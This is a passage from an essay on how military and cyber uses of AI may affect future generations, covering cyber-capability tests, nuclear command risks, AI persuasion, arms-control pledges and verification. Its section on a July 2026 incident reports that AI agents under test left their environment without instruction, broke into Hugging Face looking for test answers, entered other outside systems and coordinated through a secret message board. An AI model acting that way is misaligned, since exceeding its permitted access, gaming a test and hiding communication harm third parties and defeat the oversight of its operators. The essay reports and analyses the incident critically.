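Hays notes that many existing nuclear command systems are analogue or otherwise so old that some modern attacks don't work on them. Until 2019, one system that carried messages to the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. The danger grows when engineers connect old equipment to new digital parts, because an attacker can use the connections to insert malware, feed in false data or block traffic. A half-modernised system may therefore be more exposed than either the old system or a completely new one.

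### Secrets that somebody has already copied

An intelligence service can copy encrypted messages today and store them until it has a machine that can read them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the encryption that most secure communication relies on. Nobody is known to have built one. In August 2024 the American standards agency published new encryption methods designed to resist such a machine. The US government aims to finish most of the switch to them by 2035, but they can't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

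The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years it will take to switch to the new encryption, and *z* the years until somebody has the machine. The secret is in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

If a warhead design must stay secret for 50 years and its owner switches to new encryption in 2035, the last copy made under the old encryption will need protection until 2085.

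The Venona project shows that old intercepts can be worth keeping. During the Second World War, Soviet cryptographers reused key pages that were each meant for one message. American codebreakers noticed the mistake and were still working on the wartime messages in 1980. By then, most of the contents mattered only to historians and a few elderly spies. Most diplomatic secrets also lose their value with age, but the physics of a warhead does not change. A design that leaks in 2070 could still help a new nuclear state.

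AI's role is probably indirect. It makes hoarding more worthwhile, because software could search an archive that analysts would never have time to read. The buck-passing argument fits well here, because a government that delays the switch saves money now, while the people its secrets endanger may be children or not yet born, and they will have no way to retrieve the copies.

### What the British tests found

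One way the British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models is by measuring the longest hacking task, in hours of an expert's work, that they can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a precise trend, and few human experts had been timed on them.

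The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed one of these in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. The institute then took five months to build a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

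The institute called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That may be true of the models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more internal access than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

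For later generations, it matters whether anyone can withdraw this capability. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* cites an official expectation that open-weight models may match the Astra results in 2027. If they do, everyone who maintains old software from then on will have to assume that any attacker has at least this much skill.

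### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. During the test, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and quoted one of the company's engineers as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

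OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened between 7 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that their 91-page analysis focused on how the agents had worked together through a secret message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report acknowledged that the company had missed several warning signs before the breach and that its agents had also entered other outside systems.

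The harm from this breach was temporary, but it could have lasted much longer if the agents had altered files that thousands of other developers then built into their own products. The incident mainly weakens the assumption, common in arguments for military AI, that an operator decides what the software attacks. Someone who thinks security today benefits later generations can still support cyber tools, but she has to show that their owners can restrict them to their intended targets.

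### From a cyberattack to a nuclear war

In Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, the US Air Force's Global Strike Command lists as an open research question whether a cyberattack on nuclear command could escalate to nuclear conflict. The same page summarises Captain Connor Bergin's 2025 thesis, which points to "entanglement", meaning that the same warning and command systems often serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

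A hypothetical example shows how entanglement could turn temporary damage into a permanent loss. Two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war. One uses AI to disrupt a satellite network that helps the other aim its conventional missiles, but the satellites also detect nuclear attacks. The second state's officers lose their warning data and can't tell whether the enemy wants to win a battle or hide a first strike. They have perhaps 15 minutes to find out. Engineers could restore the network by the evening, but that wouldn't reverse a nuclear launch the president had already ordered.

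In October 2010, a badly fitted circuit card cut off normal communication with 50 American nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. The United States and Russia were on good terms, and officers traced the fault without alarm. During a war, the same fault might have looked like the start of an attack.

An intruder could also cause a crisis without disrupting anything. Spying on a command network requires much the same access as disabling it, so an officer who discovers malware cannot be sure which it was meant to do. AI adds to this problem by making intrusions easier and more frequent. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an AI agent might even enter a system connected to nuclear command without anyone having ordered it to, though the attack's investigators did not write about nuclear weapons. The agent's government could then truthfully deny responsibility, but other governments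 might not believe it.

No publicly known cyberattack has brought nuclear states close to war, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgement. A consequentialist would still take it seriously, since even a small increase in the annual risk matters a great deal if the loss is large and lasting. Bergin recommends building separate command systems for conventional forces. This would be expensive, but it would protect present and future people in the same way, and supporters of any of the four positions could accept it.

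A cyberattack could also cause lasting damage without a nuclear weapon. In his thesis, Matthew North warns that an AI system told only to destroy the enemy might cause a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, because it would look for the fastest and most permanent method. He is speculating, and a real system would have other instructions, but the effects of a meltdown can last for decades. The Chernobyl plant still has an exclusion zone around it forty years after the accident.

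### Repairs as an inheritance

AI also finds security flaws for people who want to fix them. The AI Security Institute says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with the help of recent models. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that the ordinary models refused their requests.

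The best public count of software flaws repaired by AI comes from older systems, which competed in the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The organisers inserted flaws into widely used open-source software, and the AI systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software and produced patches for 11. There is no comparable total for 2026, so nobody can say whether AI is now removing flaws faster than attackers are exploiting them.

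A software repair lasts as long as the code does, and everyone who uses the code later gets it free. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, in 2006. They found that 62 per cent of the flaws reported over seven and a half years had been there from the start of the period, and that people found fewer of these old flaws as time went on. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, so the decline was slow, but AI could make it faster.

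AI may also help to remove whole classes of security flaws. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 per cent of its security flaws came from mistakes in how programs handle a computer's memory. Newer programming languages rule out most of these mistakes, and DARPA is funding research into software that automatically translates old code into such a language. Later owners of a translated program would avoid thousands of patches, provided the translation introduced no new errors.

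These benefits go mainly to software that somebody still maintains. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, which makes things worse for any owner who doesn't install it. Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them, but a government can't switch off its missile warning system while it waits for a replacement.

Repairing software flaws is the strongest evidence in the cyber domain for the view that security now also serves later generations, since the same work protects a hospital this year and its successor in 2060. It also offers a practical test of the buck-passing argument, because a government that uses AI to find flaws can report them or save them for attack, and only reporting them leaves later people better off.

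### What armed forces mean by cognitive warfare

NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future wars, describes cognitive warfare as activity that influences, protects or disrupts how people think, in coordination with other instruments of state power, to gain an advantage over an adversary. Writers connected with the command often say that, unlike older propaganda, it aims to change how people think as well as what they think. Chinese military writers use the term "cognitive domain operations" and build on the "three warfares" their military adopted in 2003: swaying public opinion, weakening an enemy's morale and using legal arguments as a weapon.

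These definitions are broad enough to cover both a false radio message that misleads one general for an afternoon and a campaign to make a whole population distrust its courts. Only the campaign could plausibly outlast the people who started it. The word "protects" also allows a government to treat its own citizens' beliefs as something for the armed forces to defend.

### AI persuasion and how long it lasts

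The most thorough test of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

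AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. None of the groups of human persuaders came close to that:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
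| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

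Those effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, most of whom had held their conversations about ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policies, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. This is the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. But it tested isolated conversations, and someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might not return to their earlier views.

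Some changes of mind last longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later. But two months is short, and the effects of a correction may last longer than those of a campaign message.

If most of a conversation's persuasive effect fades within a year, it will not reach anyone born in 2060, so persuasion alone gives little support to the argument from rights or from buck-passing.

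### Overstated fears, and decisions that outlast a belief

Earlier fears about propaganda have often proved exaggerated. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact from a campaign, including advertising, had no effect on whom people voted for in a general election. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans with the Russian propaganda that appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful connection between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

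Neither study involved a chatbot that could answer objections, so they don't show that AI campaigns would fail too. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a campaign's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger unless they are paid.

A short-lived false belief can do permanent damage if somebody acts on it. In July 1870 the Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. Historians think the war had deeper causes, but Bismarck's version helped start it, and people only had to believe it for a few days. A forged video that misleads a president for half an hour could also help start a war. This possibility matters most to a consequentialist, because it adds to the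 annual risk of nuclear war even if every false belief soon fades.

### Corrupted records and lost trust

Future generations will have to judge our decisions, and their own, from the records we leave. Governments falsified records long before AI. In 1940 the Soviet secret police murdered about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them in the forest at Katyn. After German troops announced in 1943 that they had found graves there, the Soviet government blamed Germany and kept up the lie until 1990. But the original order, signed by Stalin, survived in a Soviet archive, and Russia published it in 1992.

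A government with today's tools could add thousands of convincing forgeries to an archive at almost no cost, and a historian might never identify the real order. False information can also enter records by accident. In the reported incident with the Chinese ship, an analyst turned a chatbot's mistake into a standard intelligence report. Officials caught the mistake, but an uncaught one could stay on file, where later analysts and software would cite it, and each citation would make it look better supported.

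Tampering with records is fairly cheap to prevent. An archive can compute a short code from each file that changes if anyone alters the file, and store the codes in several countries. The codes would show that a document existed on a certain date, but not that its contents were true. Untampered records matter most to those who see the living as trustees for future generations, because without such records later people lose options they may not know they had.

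Lost trust is harder to measure. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true scandals as fake, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians gained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place before convincing fake video was common, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that two remedies for misinformation, fact-checks and media training, made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

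A population that trusts nothing is hard to warn, although it is also hard to deceive. If a government in 2070 had to persuade its citizens that a nuclear alarm had been false, or that a rival had dismantled its warheads, it would need evidence they were willing to accept. There is no good evidence on whether parents pass this distrust on to their children.

### Rule that nobody can end

Beliefs last longest when a government controls schools and the press for years. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that people who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold strongly antisemitic views, half a century after the regime fell. Their children and grandchildren did not share those views to the same degree. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found a similar pattern after communism: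 East Germans wanted the state to do more for them than West Germans did, and at the rate the gap was shrinking, it would close in one or two generations.

Indoctrination can therefore last a lifetime, but it seems to wear off once the government behind it falls. Whether it affects people centuries from now depends on whether that government can fall.

So far, rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas drones and surveillance software would have followed orders. Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI far more advanced than today's could remove both limits, because it could enforce a ruler's instructions without human deputies and preserve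 those instructions unchanged after the ruler's death.

There is some evidence for a much weaker version of this claim. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This does not show that the technology could make a government's rule permanent. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 without help from AI, and most North Koreans have never known another government.

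If AI could make tyranny permanent, the case for defending free countries now would be stronger. But free countries could also lose their freedom from within. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among the companies that supply the best systems or those who can afford them, though cheap access might also help small campaigns. A system that guards citizens against foreign influence has to monitor what they read and say, and a later government could use it against its own opponents. Someone who supports military AI because it protects liberty has a reason to oppose the systems that would let a government rule without the cooperation of its soldiers and officials.

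## Whether one generation can hold back when its rivals may not

A government can accept that it has a duty to future generations and still automate its nuclear command, because it expects a rival to do so first. People who accept this duty disagree about what it requires in this situation. Some think the state should hold back anyway. Others reply that restraint by one side only strengthens the other, which would not help later generations.

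### A game with absent players

Game theorists call the basic problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to automate part of their nuclear command to gain speed. A state that automates alone gains an advantage in a crisis. If both do it, the advantage cancels out and the added danger remains. The payoffs here are invented and compare each outcome with a world in which both hold back:

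| | State A | State B | Later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A automates | +2 | −3 | −6 |
| Only B automates | −3 | +2 | −6 |
| Both automate | −1 | −1 | −10 |

A does better by automating, whatever B does. A gets 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −3 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and both end up worse off than if neither had. Later generations lose the most, and they can't influence the outcome because they haven't been born.

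Suppose that each government treats a share, *w*, of later people's losses as its own. If B holds back, automating is worth 2 − 6*w* to A, which is negative if *w* is more than a third. If B automates, A gets −1 − 10*w* by following and −3 − 6*w* by holding back, so it should hold back only if *w* is more than a half. A government that gives later people little weight will therefore automate whatever its rival does, and one that gives them a lot will hold back regardless. A government in between will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

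Different payoffs would change these thresholds and could reverse their order. But two governments in the middle range could fail to reach the outcome they both want, because neither could be sure what the other would do.

Rivals also face the choice again every year, which helps if they can see each other's moves. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other automating, after which both automate for good. The cheater gains 2 a year until the rival notices and loses 1 a year from then on. If the rival notices after one year, cheating benefits only a government that values next year's result at less than two-thirds of this year's. If the rival takes ten years to notice, cheating benefits any government that values each year at less than about 96 per cent of the year before. Few elected leaders value the future more than that, so restraint depends heavily on how quickly each side would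 detect the other's cheating.

The game does not describe safeguards such as a program that spots a faulty sensor, because neither side has reason to mind if the other has one. Governments may also misjudge which game they are in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody knows how much AI-powered weapons will change a battle, and that policymakers may overestimate the effect to avoid investing too little. If the same happens in nuclear command, two states could race for an advantage that neither would gain.

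### Perimeter, an inherited decision

The Soviet Union made a choice of this kind in the 1970s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply, so they began work on the Perimeter system in 1974. It entered service in 1985, and Russia still has it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who described it publicly in 1993, from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, and from *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman.

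By their accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then wait for sensor readings that showed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for the loss of contact with the General Staff. If both occurred, the crew could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a version without people, but that the Soviets rejected it.

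Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching within minutes. Perimeter can hardly have deterred anyone in Washington, because the Soviet government kept it secret. This fits his view that it was meant to calm leaders in Moscow. The drawback was that a few officers might have to decide on nuclear war based on sensor readings and the loss of contact with their superiors.

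Perimeter's present state is much less clear. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that it was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it was working and that engineers had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced he was moving two nuclear submarines. No public evidence shows whether the system now uses AI or how many people it still needs.

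Everyone under 41 was born after Perimeter entered service, presumably including most of the officers who run it. Russia has never explained why it kept the system, but the original fear remains, as Russian officials now worry about precise conventional missiles and American missile defences. Dismantling Perimeter would remove a safeguard and gain Russia very little, because nobody in Washington could see the crews leave their bunkers and Russia would get no credit for the concession.

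The United States also had command rockets, though without Perimeter's sensors. From 1967 it kept radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles. It retired them in 1991, which shows that a later government can remove an inherited system. But by then it had other ways to get orders through, and with the Cold War ending, its rival was much less frightening.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise about AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, which Lin quotes, the leaders wanted human control "instead of AI". They signed no joint text, and the promise has no legal force and includes no way for either side to know if the other broke it.

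The promise also covers only the decision. In 2022 the United States made a wider pledge, to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France endorsed nearly the same wording that year in a joint paper with the United States, and Britain has separately promised to keep human *political* control of its weapons. Lin finds all of these promises useful but incomplete, because it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing a warning or recommending targets.

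The gap already matters in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, helping to interpret vast streams of data. None of the pledges clearly forbids this use, although what the software leaves out could shape what a president believes.

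In October 2026, India joined the countries that accept the principle when the member of parliament Manish Tewari told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, which would be a stronger commitment than any of the statements on AI. Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge on human control.

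American law adds less than it may seem to. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. But Congress wrote only "should not", attached no penalty and did not cut off money for systems that break the rule. A bill that Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have banned federal funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Even if it had, a later Congress could have repealed the ban, and a court would have found it hard to examine a secret system.

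### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in December 2025, with a resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, they maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers warning and communications as well as the order to launch, so it asks for more than Biden and Xi did. But the Assembly can only recommend, and the resolution neither defines control nor provides any means of inspection.

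The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

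Three of the opponents had therefore voted against a principle they already endorsed in a narrower form. The American delegation said in debate that a separate resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook. If so, the United States was objecting mainly to outside supervision, and its vote does not show that it wants machines to decide. Even so, rivals would find little reassurance in a promise that a state makes only to itself.

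RSIS still sees the resolution as a platform for further talks, which seems a fair estimate of its value. The resolution can't restrain governments that refused to support it, but it records that 118 countries object to a risk their own descendants would share.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, unlike the resolution, and its members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it. They could have agreed on a commitment about AI, although the outcome documents of these conferences carry only political weight and do not amend the treaty. Early drafts mentioned AI in nuclear command. Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that only Russia had opposed this language and that the final draft dropped it. Rauf blames Washington as much as Moscow for the broader failure.

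Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference collapsed because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. An agreement would not have helped with AI, because the draft no longer mentioned it. The five nuclear powers in the treaty argued with one another in public but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The next conference is due in 2031.

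Countries that reject nuclear weapons have continued to meet without the countries that own them. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

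### The Rome Declaration

The most detailed request so far comes from people who don't govern. More than 200 Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI researchers, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026, two months after Leo XIV's encyclical. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes the meeting.

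The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, to preserve meaningful human control. It also asks nuclear states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, stop cyber operations against one another's command systems, and carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways someone could misuse or manipulate them. The signatories refer to their responsibility towards future generations and close by saying that those generations' survival is at stake.

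The declaration binds nobody, and its central phrase doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what counts as reckless. Almost every government would agree to forbid recklessness, but each would say that its own software was careful. The term *human control* is also vague. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account by one of the organising groups, says that speakers repeatedly raised the difficulty of defining it. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thinks the declaration's practical value will depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

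The fail-safe reviews are more promising than the treaty, because a state can carry one out alone and benefits even if no rival does the same. The United States did so in the early 1990s, when a commission under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined its safeguards against unauthorised launch.

### When a supplier holds back

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, which can also refuse to allow some uses. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a contract worth up to $200 million, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but said a private company could not decide which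 lawful operations the armed forces might carry out.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

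Neither of Anthropic's exceptions was about nuclear command. But The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that the official was unhappy with the answer. Anthropic disputed this account and said it had agreed to missile defence.

The companies faced a version of the same problem as the states. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a less careful supplier had not simply taken over. Still, one firm's refusal could not keep the technology from the armed forces. The refusal's main effect was to start a public argument about terms that the two sides would otherwise have settled in private.

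The dispute also showed how quickly software becomes hard to remove. The Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for less than two years but still needed six months to replace it. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran the day after the president's order. A warning system that officers had trained on for twenty years would be much harder to withdraw.

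A company's limits are also a poor substitute for law when the danger could last for decades. An unelected chief executive sets them, and the next one can drop them. People who want limits for the sake of later generations have good reason to welcome a supplier's refusal, but not to depend on it.

### Checking what nobody can see

Lin doubts that states can reach a worthwhile agreement to limit AI that threatens one another's nuclear forces, and calls any such agreement "fundamentally unverifiable". In earlier arms control, states could use satellites to watch a rival build submarines and missile silos. But companies and laboratories develop AI indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors could not tell what a military computer was doing without reading the code running on it, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Each state would also have to give up software that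 might be useful in other ways.

In the repeated game, this is the case in which a rival takes ten years to notice cheating, or never does. Checking what a rival is doing has also become harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Rauf notes that for the first time since 1972, the two countries have no agreed ceilings, inspections or data exchanges.

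Lin's argument is convincing for software that finds submarines, because a state can gain much from it and easily hide it. He is more hopeful about the dangers that a state creates for itself. A government that keeps AI out of its launch decisions because it fears a mistake does not need to inspect its rivals. If it takes that fear seriously, automating while its rival holds back is no longer worth +2, and the dilemma may disappear.

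The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues instead that cooperative agreements should turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A rule about what crews and forces do could sometimes be easier to check than a rule about code. Lin gives an example of how the two are connected. Some states may plan to launch their silo-based missiles as soon as they detect an attack, because the missiles would not survive it. A state that got rid of those missiles would have less reason to act on a false warning, whether a person or a machine produced it. Satellites can see an empty silo, so two states could check that the missiles were gone and limit the harm from faulty software without inspecting the code. Lin does not say that they should scrap the missiles, and many American planners would object that doing so would weaken deterrence.

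Other safeguards work because each side can check them with its own equipment. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before they test long-range missiles, and each has satellites that would detect an unannounced launch. Some safeguards need no checking. In 1962 the American official John McNaughton publicly described how the United States was putting electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would do the same. Locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too, so the United States lost no advantage by sharing the idea.

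The safeguards that matter most for decision support are the hardest to check. Two states could agree that officers must compare every AI assessment with the raw data before anyone briefs the president, but neither could see whether the other's officers did so or only ticked a box. For now, such an agreement would rest on each state's interest in avoiding its own mistakes, which is real but easily forgotten in a crisis.

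### Giving later people a voice

An agreement between two governments would still leave out future generations, who have the most to lose. Reformers have devised several ways to represent them, mostly for environmental and social policy, but few have been applied to nuclear command.

The simplest option is an expiry date. A law could allow the armed forces to use an AI system for ten years, then require a new vote, so that people who were children at the first vote could take part in the second. American surveillance law shows how this works when the details are secret. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, but only until a set date. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines led to public debate and some new restrictions, and officials released information they might otherwise have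 withheld. But each time, only the agencies and a few legislators knew most of the evidence for renewal, so opponents had to argue against successes they could not examine.

Expiry dates can also do harm if they apply to the limits on a weapon rather than to the weapon itself. When New START expired, its limits ended but the arsenals remained. A government concerned about lock-in would let the automated system lapse unless somebody renewed it, and would keep the limits on its use in force.

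Lapsing is possible only if officers can manage without the system, which is one of Lin's six conditions. Armed forces can test this by regularly switching the AI off and seeing how officers do. They sometimes recover an old skill. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite navigation. It was able to do this because enough people still knew the method. In nuclear command, outsiders would probably never see the results of such drills, since an enemy could learn from a bad result where to attack. Being able to remove a system would also do little to reassure a rival, because the owner could switch it back on within hours.

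Impact statements would require officials to write down how a system might affect the risk of war over its lifetime, including after rivals had copied it. American agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects since 1970. In the late 1970s, the US Navy built a storage site in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and it refused to say whether it would keep any there. Local groups sued to make it publish an assessment of the accident risk, but in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to. The Navy might still have had a duty to prepare an assessment for its own use, but the courts could not find out whether it had done so. A secret assessment of AI in nuclear command would not help a citizen who wanted to stop the project, but it could still help the officials who wrote it, and decades later their successors could compare its forecast with what happened.

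### A commissioner for people not yet born

Wales has the best-known commissioner for future generations, under a law that its parliament passed in 2015. The law requires public bodies, including the Welsh government, local councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises them, monitors their progress and can review how a body makes its decisions. The commissioner cannot veto a decision but can make formal recommendations, which a body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The body must also publish its response.

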